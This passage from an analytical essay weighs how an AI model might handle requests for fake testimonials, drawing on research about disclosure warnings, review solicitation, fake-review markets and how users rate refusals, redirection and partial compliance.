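In April 2017, FTC staff sent more than 90 letters reminding influencers and marketers to disclose paid Instagram posts. From 1 May to 12 June, the American advocacy group Public Citizen tracked the 46 influencers who had received a letter. According to its report, *Investigation Shows That FTC's Reminder Letters Are Ineffective at Disclosing Paid Posts* (2017), 327 of their 412 ads, or 79%, did not meet the FTC's standards. Only one influencer who posted sponsored content complied every time.

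The data don't fully support the title. Public Citizen gives no disclosure rate for the same influencers before the letters, or for similar influencers who received none. If the 46 had properly disclosed 5% of their ads before the letters, 21% would be a large improvement. The group had also asked the FTC for enforcement and was arguing that letters weren't enough. Still, most of the ads counted were non-compliant even though the influencers had just been told the rule, so ignorance can't explain all of the omissions. FTC records show that the agency had sent 21 follow-up warnings by September, and the National Law Review reports that they went to recipients of the April letters.

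A later round of letters seems to have had more effect. The Examination's *Snack recipe or advertising?* reports that the FTC warned a group of dietitians, a physician and a fitness coach about particular posts. By 5 December all of them had deleted those posts, and at least six of the nutrition influencers had begun to disclose more explicitly, some by naming the sponsor aloud. Digiday's *In creator marketing, loose disclosures are finally catching up* (2025) places the FTC's letters to influencers from this period in late 2023 and early 2024, and puts possible fines at more than $50,000 per violation.

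This was a small group under press scrutiny, and there was again no comparison group. But the contrast with 2017 is plausible, because a warning about a specific post is harder to ignore than a general reminder, particularly if it carries the threat of a fine. An assistant can give specific advice on a draft before anyone publishes it, but it can't threaten a fine.

British evidence is similarly mixed. In 2024 the ASA rechecked 122 Instagram accounts from a 2021 report and found that the share of their ads with adequate disclosure had risen from 35% to 49%. It attributes part of the rise to its own monitoring and enforcement. However, its methods had changed, and it had originally picked accounts that people had complained about. Accounts chosen for bad behaviour tend to look better on a second check even if nobody intervenes.

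#### Guidance and automatic labels

Sun and colleagues found that 15 of the 30 most common affiliate programmes on YouTube publicly told their members how to disclose. Videos linked to those programmes were 11 percentage points more likely to be clearly compliant. The share that failed to comply was 3.5 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 20 points lower to 14 points higher, so that difference could be due to chance.

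Instructions may help people who already disclose to do it better, but do little for people who disclose nothing. That would be consistent with a prompt helping people who are confused about how to disclose, but not people who are unwilling to. The intervals are too wide to be confident of this, and companies that publish guidance may also police their members more strictly.

The other kind of help was a tool in YouTube's Shopping programme that automatically adds the words "Earns commission" to products a creator tags. After the researchers balanced the samples by category and channel size, clear compliance was 45 points higher among Shopping videos than among ordinary ones. Some of this gap comes from their method, because they counted every automatic label as a clear disclosure, although FTC staff warn that some tools of this kind produce labels that are fleeting, too small or badly placed.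 The comparison is also observational, and creators who join the programme may differ from those who don't.

Even so, the tool has an advantage over advice because the creator doesn't have to remember anything. An assistant can do the same by writing the disclosure into the draft. If the owner mentions Dana's free cleans, her testimonial can begin "The company gave me three free cleans in return for this review." As with a sample label inside a quotation, the owner then has to delete the disclosure to hide the truth. Nobody seems to have tested this with an assistant, but it should most help owners who intend to disclose but forget.

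Disclosure also requires the assistant to know about the tie. Given only the request for five testimonials, it doesn't know about Dana or the free cleans, so it can only add a general line about mentioning any gifts.

### Prompts and oaths in other settings

Experiments on other kinds of conduct can suggest how large an effect to expect. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised trial on Twitter. When software flagged a draft post as offensive, users in the treatment group saw a message inviting them to reconsider. They could edit the post, abandon it or send it anyway.

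Of every 100 tweets that triggered the message, users sent 69 unchanged, revised 22 and abandoned 9. Many of the revisions didn't make the tweet less offensive. The treatment group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. If 50 of every 100 owners with a tie would otherwise not disclose it, a disclosure prompt with the same proportional effect would reduce that number to about 47.

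That comparison is loose. A pause helps someone who writes an insult in anger and may regret it a minute later, but an owner who doesn't mention a free clean usually isn't angry. The Twitter trial therefore applies mainly to people who act without thinking. It is weak evidence about other groups. A prompt could work considerably better for owners who have never heard of the rule, because it gives them new information, and it could have no effect on sellers who leave out the disclosure deliberately.

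Research on honesty oaths deals more directly with temptation. Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024). More than 21,000 British and American participants played an online game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect.

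Everyone in the game knew their true income, so nobody misreported it out of ignorance. The study is therefore relevant to people who know the facts and are tempted to misrepresent them, such as an owner who would rather not mention the free cleans. But the participants made a commitment, whereas a disclosure prompt only gives the owner advice. An assistant could get closer to an oath by ending the draft with a line for the owner to complete, such as "I confirm that Dana is a client and has approved these words," though a professional seller of fake reviews would readily complete it. The stakes in the game were also small compared with the income that a run of good testimonials might bring.

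The results for different oaths varied so much that wording clearly matters, but neither the experts nor the laypeople whom Zickfeld and colleagues asked correctly predicted which oaths would work best. A developer would therefore have to test its disclosure prompts instead of picking the one that sounds most persuasive.

A better-known study, since retracted, should not be counted as evidence for putting an assistant's disclosure prompt before the testimonial. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the original team and other researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The following year the blog *Data Colada* published strong evidence that the data from one of the experiments, about car insurance, were fabricated, and the journal retracted the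 paper. There may still be practical reasons to put a disclosure first, since readers are more likely to see it there.

### Can disclosing a tie make the praise less honest?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment suggesting that a disclosure can do harm rather than simply have no effect.

Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the participant knew about it. Participants who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

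The researchers suggested that advisers may have inflated their figures because they expected the other person to discount them. Advisers may also have felt that a fair warning gave them permission to exaggerate. Either could happen with a testimonial. Once "I received three free cleans" is at the top, Dana or the owner may feel freer to leave in "they have never once been late". The result applies to people with a real tie who are basically willing to be open about it, the group that a disclosure prompt is supposed to help.

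Sah narrowed the finding in a 2019 paper, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, which found that disclosure could make advisers less biased where the setting emphasised a duty to put the client first, as in medicine. Marketing has no equally strong norm. An assistant could make up for this a little by adding a second sentence to its prompt, asking the owner to check that everything in the testimonial happened as described. This would at least direct the owner's attention to false claims, which a disclosure can't fix.

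Advisers in the coin experiment also couldn't avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have one. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to decline it, so that they had nothing to disclose. Similarly, if a line about free cleans would look awkward on the home page, the cleaning company's owner can stop giving them in exchange for praise and ask a client who paid full price for a testimonial.

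## Whether an offer to ask real customers replaces the fake review

If a client who paid full price writes her own testimonial, the owner doesn't need to invent one or disclose anything. The assistant's offer to help ask customers for feedback can lead to such a testimonial, but only if the owner sends the request, some customers answer, and the owner is satisfied enough with their answers not to get fake testimonials anyway.

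### A sound message and a faulty one

For the cleaning company, the assistant could write:

> Hello [name], we cleaned your flat on [date]. What went well, and what didn't? You can reply to this email or post a review on Google at [link]. If you reply, may we quote you on our website, and under what name?

The question is neutral because customers can answer it as easily with a complaint as with a compliment. The link saves them from searching for the company's listing. Google lets businesses create such a link, or a QR code, and suggests putting it on receipts, in thank-you emails and at the end of chats. The request for permission matters because a client who is happy to reply privately may not want her name on the company's home page.

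The owner can choose which email replies to quote on her home page, but she can't edit or leave out what customers post on Google.

A faulty version might go only to clients who have already complimented the company:

> Hello [name], we're thrilled you loved your clean! Give us five stars on Google and take 10% off your next visit. If anything wasn't perfect, please email us instead.

This message assumes the answer, pays for a rating (which section 465.4 forbids) and steers complaints away from the public listing.

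Choosing which clients to ask would distort the average rating even without the discount. Suppose 45 of the company's 60 clients would give it five stars and the other 15 would give it two. If the owner wrote to all 60 and everyone answered, the average would be 4.25. If she wrote only to the 45, it would be 5. Every review would be honest, so a shopper who read them all might not notice that any were missing.

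### What the law and the platforms allow

The first message is safer under American law. If the owner sends it to all her clients, it falls under the review rule's exemption for general requests. The rule doesn't specifically prohibit asking only the happy ones, but FTC staff warn that this could violate the FTC Act, citing section 255.2(d) of the Endorsement Guides. They also say that paying customers to change or remove truthful negative reviews may violate the Act. If the owner wants to write to an unhappy client, the assistant can draft an apology and an offer to put things right that doesn't depend on whether the client changes or removes the review.

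The FTC's *Soliciting and Paying for Online Reviews* advises marketers to learn platforms' own rules before asking for reviews. Google allows businesses to remind customers to leave reviews but bans offering anything in exchange, including discounted services, even if the reward doesn't depend on praise. A discount for an honest review can therefore comply with the FTC's review rule and still break Google's policy. According to the marketing company SOCi, Google also prohibits screening customers to find those who will leave good reviews.

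Search Engine Land's *Yelp increasingly cracking down on 'review solicitation' across the internet* quotes a Yelp policy against asking customers, mailing-list subscribers, friends, family or anyone else for a review. According to Practical Ecommerce, Yelp reasons that most owners will ask only their happy customers, which biases the listing over time. Weave's *Should You Ask Customers for Reviews on Yelp?* quotes Yelp's argument that even asking everyone can create a bias away from "organically motivated reviews", and that businesses become hard to compare if only some of them ask.

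Yelp now also asks reviewers "Did this business ask you to write a review?" just before they post, according to Local Visibility System (2026), a marketing blog whose author calls the policy horrible. Yelp promises to keep the answer confidential.

The same message asking customers for a review can be acceptable with a Google link but break Yelp's policy with a Yelp link. An assistant should find out which site the owner means before writing the message, or at least mention the difference.

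### How many customers answer, and what they say

In its second argument, Yelp treats unprompted reviews as the proper standard. In *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, Karaman (2021) tested how well such reviews represent all customers.

Karaman used data from a large hotel group that emailed satisfaction surveys to its guests. From 2014, the group asked a random selection of people who had completed the survey to post a review on its website, without offering a reward. Her main sample has 389,789 survey takers, and the group asked about a quarter of them. Everyone had already rated their stay privately on a scale from 1 to 10, so she could compare the guests who posted with those who didn't.

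The coefficients of her statistical model imply these chances of posting a review:

| Private rating | Not asked | Asked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% | About 40 times |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% | About 160 times |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% | About 100 times |

Very few guests posted unless the hotel group asked them, and the angriest were the most likely to do so. Asking increased posting at every level of satisfaction, but the proportional increase was greatest among guests with middling experiences. Reviews from guests whom the group had asked were therefore more representative. Karaman measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

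$$D = \sum_s a_s \log\frac{a_s}{b_s}$$

Here *a* is the share of all guests who gave the private rating *s*, and *b* is the share of reviewers who gave it. *D* is zero when the two distributions match. *D* was 0.078 for reviewers who posted without being asked and 0.016 for those who had been asked.

In Karaman's simulation of a typical hotel, asking guests for reviews hardly changes the average public rating, which is 4.51 stars if the hotel asks everyone and 4.49 if it asks nobody. Both are higher than the 4.41 average of guests' private ratings, because very satisfied guests are common and post a disproportionate share of the reviews in either case.

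These results weaken Yelp's objection to asking everyone, but they don't resolve its concern that owners will ask selectively. Karaman considered data from TripAdvisor's review-request service unsuitable because some hotels had prompted only the guests they expected to be pleased.

She also found that asking guests for reviews may reduce the complaints they post elsewhere. For one week in January 2014, the group asked for reviews at a random set of hotels, including 151 in the United States. Over the next 120 days, she estimates, these hotels received 48% fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor than they otherwise would have. She attributes this to angry guests writing one review on the hotel's own site and feeling no need to write another. If so, a business could use requests to keep complaints away from the sites where shoppers compare companies. But the estimated drop is only 0.14 one-star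 reviews per hotel, or about 21 in total, and she found no significant effect on any other star rating.

The cleaning company shouldn't expect more than half of its clients to respond. The hotel guests were loyalty-programme members who had just finished a survey, and the hotel group had already converted their survey score into a star rating for them to post. Only about 2% of guests who received a survey invitation completed it. If half of those posted a review when asked, the process produced about one review for every hundred invitations.

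#### Reminders and coupons on Airbnb

Airbnb got a much better response. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, analyse an experiment the company ran from April 2014 to May 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. Both researchers worked for Airbnb during part of the project and have held its stock.

In an experiment, Airbnb emailed guests who had not left a review within about eight or nine days of checking out. Guests of listings in the control group got an ordinary reminder, while the others were also offered a $25 coupon for a review, whether good or bad. The review rate was 24% with the reminder alone and 37% with the coupon. Both groups received a reminder, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 24% would have posted without one.

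The coupon lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars and the share of reviews with positive text from 94.1% to 93.2%. Fradkin and Holtz conclude that it led more guests with mediocre experiences to leave reviews. Even with the coupon, guests who had complained to customer service were less likely to leave a review. A discount from the cleaning company might instead raise ratings, because the offer would come from the business under review. Fradkin and Holtz cite earlier research suggesting that buyers may respond to a seller's rebate with a kinder review.

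The extra reviews did little for hosts. A review prompted by the coupon increased a listing's bookings by 9.1% over 120 days, but the stays were shorter, and total nights and revenue did not detectably change. One reason is that most listings would have received a review soon anyway. In the control group, 73% of listings eventually got one, compared with 78% in the coupon group, and the control group's median first review came only six days later. Airbnb also hid a listing's star rating until it had three reviews, which reduced the effect of any single review.

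The cleaning company's first testimonial might be worth more than this, because its home page has no steady flow of reviews. But the effect on sales is uncertain even for large retailers. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales*, say it is unclear whether requests produce reviews where future buyers most value them.

The owner needs only five replies. If she writes to 60 past clients, she would get about 14 at Airbnb's 24% rate, and probably none at the hotel group's 1%. A small company whose clients know the cleaners by name could plausibly do better than either.

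### What sellers get from fake reviews

Even 14 honest replies may not satisfy an owner who wanted something else from the fake reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines what sellers buy and what they gain from it. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products promoted there between October 2019 and June 2020. A separate count in 2020 found about 23 of these groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day.

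In a typical deal, the reviewer buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review and receives a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Sellers wanted American reviewers who had posted reviews before, and encouraged them to write at length and add photos. Because the reviewer buys the product, Amazon marks the review as a verified purchase. An assistant can write the text of such a review but can't supply the purchase or the account, so offering to write a request for customer feedback instead affects only part of what these sellers need.

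He and colleagues also calculated how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review:

$$Q = \frac{1 - m + t + f + c}{m - c}$$

In this formula, *m* is the seller's gross margin as a share of the price, *t* is sales tax (6.56%), *f* is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and *c* is Amazon's commission (8% in some categories). If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to break even on a fake review. If it costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. At the same price, fake reviews therefore pay off after fewer extra sales for a product that is cheaper to make, which is often a worse product.

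An invented testimonial on the cleaning company's own site costs even less, because the owner has no purchase to refund and no platform commission to pay. A single extra booking would more than cover the cost.

#### Speed, volume and certain praise

Sales had tended to fall in the weeks before sellers started recruiting, so many sellers probably wanted a quick recovery. After recruiting began, weekly new reviews roughly doubled. Their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then returned to its earlier level within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for more than four weeks but dropped significantly once the seller stopped recruiting.

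Advertising or price cuts could have caused some of the rise in sales. To isolate the reviews' effect, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought fake reviews just before the deletions lost the benefit of them but otherwise behaved like the other sellers. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews had significantly increased sales.

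Customers may take days or weeks to answer a feedback request, whereas an assistant can invent five testimonials in seconds. A request also can't produce more replies than the business has customers, and it can't guarantee praise, although the Airbnb and hotel ratings suggest that a reasonably good business will mostly receive it.

But genuine reviews may last longer. Amazon deleted about half of the reviews of the products in the study, after an average delay of more than 100 days. The cleaning company can send the same message after every job and has much less reason to fear that a platform will remove the reviews. This gives an owner who expects to be in business next year a good reason to ask real customers, but it won't persuade a seller who needs sales this week.

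### Which owners would accept

The offer best suits an owner who has customers but has never asked them for feedback. In the hotel data, fewer than 2% of guests posted a review unasked, however good or bad their stay. A lack of reviews is therefore weak evidence that customers are unhappy, and an owner who thinks she has to invent praise may be wrong. A message to 60 clients could get her real praise within a week or two.

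A new company has no customers to ask. Airbnb's coupons had the same limitation, because they went only to guests of listings that already had a booking. Fradkin and Holtz acknowledge that the coupons couldn't help hosts who got no bookings because they had no reviews, which is known as the cold-start problem.

For a new cleaning company, the assistant can draft a review request to send after the first job. Until then, it can write copy in the company's own voice, such as a list of what each clean includes or a promise to redo unsatisfactory work. None of this gives the owner a testimonial right away, so they may still look for a tool that will invent one.

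New sellers were a small part of the market that He and colleagues observed. Only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products had started recruiting reviewers within a month of appearing on Amazon. The median product had been there for about five months, and most already had some reviews. But these were physical goods, and where the researchers could trace the seller through American trademark records, 84% of the products came from China. New local services may use fake reviews at a different rate.

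#### Sellers with a poor product

A seller with a bad product has good reason to reject the offer, because honest customers would describe the product's faults. Theorists disagree about how common such sellers are among buyers of fake reviews. He et al. discuss a 2006 model by Dellarocas in which good sellers buy the most fakes, because a higher rating brings them disproportionately more sales. In that case, fake reviews would work much like advertising, and many sellers who buy them would have satisfied customers to ask.

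Sherry He and colleagues conclude from Amazon data that fake reviews mainly served low-quality products and deceived the people who bought them. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the proportion of one-star reviews rose substantially, even for new products, and these reviews focused more on product quality than others did. But they accept that ratings are an imperfect measure of harm. The products also had a respectable average of 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers, though earlier campaigns may have inflated that average.

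Evidence from Yelp is closer to the cleaning company's situation. Luca and Zervas, whose study He and colleagues summarise, used the reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as a proxy for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for businesses with low ratings, for independent restaurants and for restaurants with a larger number of close competitors. Boston University quotes a Yelp vice-president who responded to the research by saying that businesses without a good online reputation "will try to create one by submitting phony reviews".

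A low rating doesn't always mean the business is bad, though. In Karaman's data, the angriest guests were more than twice as likely as the happiest to post a review without being asked. A cleaning company might have three harsh reviews and fifty satisfied clients who have never posted. It would have more to gain than almost any other business from asking all its clients for reviews, and its owner may also be strongly tempted to buy fake ones.

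A developer could estimate how many owners accept the offer by counting how often they reply "No, just write them", but the chat wouldn't show whether those who accepted the draft ever sent it.

### When no customer can supply the text

Uppaal and colleagues found that models gave safer answers when they switched to a safer task, but the new task must also be useful to the person asking. A designer may have no contact with the client's customers, and a cleaning company in a novel has no real customers to ask. A teacher or researcher who needs examples of fake praise can't use genuine testimonials.

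If the assistant writes both a description to fill the testimonial box and a message for the client to send to customers, the client can start collecting real quotations while the designer finishes the site.

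## What the conditions cost honest users

Users can ignore an unwanted extra, such as a message to customers that a designer didn't ask for, in a second or two. The burden is greater if the assistant sends the extra instead of the requested text, or alters the text so that it no longer serves its purpose. It also depends on who is asking. A designer can quickly delete a sample label, but the same label on a real customer's review would make the review false.

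### Mock-ups, novels and lessons

Placeholders inconvenience designers the least. Designers have long filled unfinished pages with "lorem ipsum", scrambled Latin that clients won't mistake for final copy, so they are used to placeholder text. Blanks can still distort the layout, because "[what was cleaned]" takes up less room than "the oven, both bathrooms and the stairs". The assistant can avoid this by giving a length, as in "[what was cleaned, about ten words]". A label inside each quotation adds a line to every box, which the designer has to delete before judging the page.

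The novelist has the opposite needs. Suppose the heroine looks up a rival cleaning firm and finds five glowing quotations on its website. The writer wants invented names and details, but a template full of blanks leaves the writer to supply them. A label in the middle of the text interrupts the scene, and advice about disclosing free cleans is irrelevant to fictional customers. Readers already know that the customers in a novel are invented, so if the writer mentions the novel, the assistant has no reason to add anything. If the writer sends only the bare request, a label above the quotations does almost no harm, because the writer won't copy it into the manuscript. Unfortunately, a label there is also the easiest for a seller to leave out.

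A teacher can't ask pupils to pick out the fake reviews if each one is labelled "not a real customer", but the teacher can move the labels to an answer sheet.

A researcher building a detector may need thousands of unlabelled fake reviews, since a detector trained on labelled ones could learn to spot only the label. If the assistant always words the label the same way, the researcher can strip it from the whole collection with one line of code. A seller with a large batch of fake reviews can do the same, and varying the wording would slow both down. Refusal would hinder the researcher much more than a label. Meng and colleagues could not have tested whether shoppers recognise machine-written reviews without a model that would write convincing ones.

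### The owner who drafts for a client

The owner whose client said "write something and I'll sign it off" has an honest purpose, but FTC staff still expect a business to have a reasonable basis for any testimonial text it supplies. Staff don't list what would count as one. An email from Dana, a note of a phone call or the record of her bookings would presumably help, though staff warn that their answers are not a safe harbour from liability.

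If the assistant asks what Dana said about the service, an owner with notes can answer in one line. An owner without notes may have to call Dana, which could take ten minutes, but she needed a basis for the text anyway. A fair account of the work the conditions add for her would therefore include typing the answer but not the call.

### The customer who wants help with the words

The client with the wine-stained carpet might ask an assistant herself, "Help me write a review of my cleaners. They got red wine out two hours before my daughter's party." She has explained who she is and what happened, so most of the conditions make no sense. The label "not a real customer" would be untrue, and she has no customers to write to. If the assistant added a paragraph about the penalties for fake reviews, it would be treating her as a suspect.

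She would get more from an assistant that sticks to what she reported and asks about anything missing. *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a chatbot that works this way, interviewing a buyer about a product and then drafting a review and a star rating from the answers. The researchers recruited 100 people for each version of the system and afterwards asked them whether they had "felt burdened" by the interview. Every question uses up some of the time that the draft is supposed to save. Participants were also asked to rate the product again themselves, which provides a check on the system's rating.

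A warning about a site's AI policy could be worth her time. According to Science Says' *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026), Tripadvisor deletes AI-generated reviews and bans the people who post them. If she were reviewing a hotel there, a sentence about that policy could save her account. Amazon and Trustpilot accept AI-assisted reviews, so the assistant would need to know where she planned to post.

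### How people rated five kinds of reply

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much people mind being refused, redirected or given less than they asked for, though with requests other than reviews and testimonials. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings in all.

Every participant used four simulated chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, the participant chose two topics and read a harmless-looking question about each, one with a benign motive and the other with a malicious one. In the benign version of "How do vaccines work?", the participant was a medical student with an assignment, and in the malicious version they were writing a speech that falsely claimed vaccines were harmful.

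OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal that gives a reason
- redirection, which declines the request and offers related, safer information
- partial compliance, which appears cooperative but stays vague or incomplete
- full compliance.

Some participants got full answers to their benign questions and one of the other four styles for each malicious question. For the rest it was the other way round. Everyone therefore saw four full answers and one example of each other style, and rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7 straight after reading it. The regression results imply these average scores:

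| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Would use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

People rated full compliance best on every measure. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points, compared with 3.45 for a direct refusal, and it also lowered every other positive measure by less than half as much as refusal did. The motive Zheng and colleagues assigned made almost no difference to the ratings.

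#### The honest half of the sample

Those averages mix benign and malicious roles. For the benign roles alone, adding up the coefficients of a further regression shows that satisfaction was lower than with a full answer by 1.6 points for partial compliance, 3.0 for redirection, 3.2 for a refusal with a reason and 3.9 for a direct refusal.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the same regression that people in malicious roles reacted worse to refusals than people in benign ones. I don't think their design supports this. The regression estimates separate effects for the motive, the style of reply and whether the chatbot had treated the person appropriately. But the motive and the style together determine whether the treatment was appropriate, because refusing was a mistake exactly when the question was benign. The split among the three effects is therefore arbitrary, and only their totals are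 meaningful. When the effects are added together, satisfaction after direct refusals is about 0.7 points lower in the benign roles, the opposite of what the paper concludes. After partial compliance, the two groups were almost equally satisfied.

#### What this suggests about the four responses

The offer to write a feedback request most closely resembles redirection, which people found about as unsatisfying as a refusal with a reason. Uppaal and colleagues found that replies which moved to a safer task were unsafe much less often than other answers, so the reply that best protects shoppers may be one that users dislike. But the example of redirection in Zheng and colleagues' taxonomy only offers to "suggest some general resources", whereas the cleaning company's owner would receive a finished message she could send that afternoon. She might well rate that higher, though a designer who needed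 text for a box probably wouldn't.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and contains no explicit refusal. Such a reply is covert, unlike a sample label or placeholder, so the score for partial compliance does not measure the use of either.

The transparency scores suggest that the concealment worked. Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason (4.41 against 4.25). The gap is small and may be due to chance, but people clearly didn't penalise the vague reply for hiding its limits. Some of its popularity may depend on users not noticing what is missing, a benefit that an assistant would lose by openly leaving blanks. A reply with a sample label gives the user the full text, so it could easily score above partial compliance and not far below a full answer, but the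 experiment didn't test one.

#### Limits of the experiment

None of the 20 questions was a request for a review, and most were requests for information. Almost anyone would be annoyed if an assistant refused to answer "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", but more people might find it reasonable for an assistant to refuse to invent customers. If so, the experiment overstates the downside of refusing to write testimonials.

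The participants were also playing roles. Someone imagining they were a medical student had no real assignment due, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether participants stayed in role. Each exchange ended after one reply, so participants couldn't explain themselves or ask again. The replies came from a model that was current in early 2025, and today's assistants may decline more gracefully.

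Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models of that period, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less often than the other refusal styles. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last of the four styles.

The most important limit is that the ratings measure only how much people liked the replies. Nobody in a malicious role actually gave the speech about vaccines or abandoned it, so the experiment can't show which replies deter abuse. A reply could even be popular with dishonest users because it does little to stop them.

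WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share their logs in return for free access. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that WildChat users were more likely to challenge the assistant after a refusal (relative risk ratio 1.55, 95% interval 1.26 to 1.90). This fits the frustration that Zheng and colleagues measured, but refusals tend to follow contentious requests, and people who make those may be more inclined to argue anyway. The paper has no WildChat estimate for disclaimers, which would have been more relevant to labels.

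### Reviews during Italy's ChatGPT restriction

Satisfaction scores also leave out customers who give up and never post a review. In 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks, which provided a rough test of this.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) used the interruption to study TripAdvisor hotel reviews, with Germany and France for comparison. Their June 2026 journal article added Spain and Greece. Market Business News reports that the article covers 1,930 hotels in Italy and 2,979 in the other four countries.

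The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy. In an invented example, weekly reviews fall from 1,000 to 970 in Italy during the restriction and from 1,000 to 990 elsewhere. The method would attribute ten of the 30 missing Italian reviews to the season or another shared cause, and the other 20 to the loss of ChatGPT. This works only if Italian reviews would otherwise have followed the same trend as reviews elsewhere, which may not hold because holiday patterns differ between countries.

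Science Says reports that, across 117,816 reviews, access to ChatGPT was associated with modest increases of 2% in the number of reviews and 9% in their length. The effects were clearest for reviews written on desktop devices. The language also became more subjective and extreme, and one- and two-star reviews became more negative.

If an assistant had refused to help, travellers would have lost about 20 honest reviews in every thousand if all the additional reviews came from real guests, but they would have benefited if all were fabricated. Each result fits both explanations. Copying text from ChatGPT is easier at a desk, both for real guests and for someone producing fakes all day. Harsher one-star reviews could come from angry guests who accepted a stronger draft or from rival hotels.

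A booking site that accepts reviews only from people who paid for a room could separate honest reviews from fake ones much better. If access to ChatGPT raised the number of reviews there too, most of the additional reviews would presumably be honest.

The figures are also a poor guide to how milder conditions would affect honest users, since Italians lost ChatGPT for every purpose and no one tested a sample label or a placeholder. The figures date from April 2023, and many more people use AI assistants now. Losing help with reviews could therefore have a larger effect, although people would also have more tools to switch to.

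The stronger language suggests that helping too freely can also do harm. Science Says gives the example of a guest who doesn't like her room and a draft that says she hates it. If she posts that draft, she misreports her own opinion and hurts the hotel. None of the four responses would prevent this. The assistant would have to match the strength of what the guest said.

### How many requests there are, and how many are dishonest

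Whether this burden on honest users is justified depends partly on how many of the people who ask for reviews intend to deceive. There seems to be no published count of review or testimonial requests in public chat logs, although several projects have sorted the logs by topic.

Two Washington Post journalists, Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman, classified a random sample of 458 WildChat conversations. As Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots*, 21% were creative writing and roleplay, and 15% concerned work or business. The sample is too small to support any conclusions about testimonials. If one conversation in a thousand included a request for one, the sample would have a 63% chance of containing none.

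*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a larger edition of WildChat and logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing and editing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but only 3.5% of Copilot ones, while professional writing and editing made up 1.0% of both. The request for five cleaning-company testimonials could belong to either category, or arguably to "Shopping and eCommerce". The gap in creative writing also shows that shares measured on one service can't be assumed to hold on another.

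*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) sorted the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics and left out any prompt shorter than 32 characters. That rule would exclude "Write 5 fake reviews for me", which has 27 characters. The researchers warn that their topics might not reflect real-world use.

A researcher could get a usable count of requests by searching all of WildChat for "testimonial" and "review" and reading the results. The count wouldn't show what share came from abusers, because the cleaning-company request reads the same whoever sends it. People who plan fraud may also avoid a service that shares their conversations. Nobody can estimate the share from the number of fake reviews online either, since Meng and colleagues say the relative scale of fraud in product reviews is unknown.

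The shares of honest and dishonest use depend on whether one counts people or requests. Suppose 95 honest people each make two requests and five dishonest sellers each make 200. The sellers are only 5% of the people, but they send 1,000 of the 1,190 requests, or 84%. Rytr's records suggest that such heavy use by a small group is realistic, since a few subscribers generated reviews by the thousand. Counting people is the right way to measure how many of them a condition annoys, but the calculation below counts requests because each one brings its own burden or risk.

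### When a condition is worth its cost

Let *a* be the share of requests that come from abusers and *d* the fraction of those that the condition deters. *H* is the harm done by one fake testimonial, and *c* is the cost of the condition to an honest user. If each abusive request would lead to one fake, the condition pays when

$$a\,d\,H > (1-a)\,c$$

The left side is the harm prevented per request, and the right side is the burden on honest users. Measuring both in minutes of an honest user's time makes them comparable. Dividing by *ad* gives the smallest *H* that justifies the condition:

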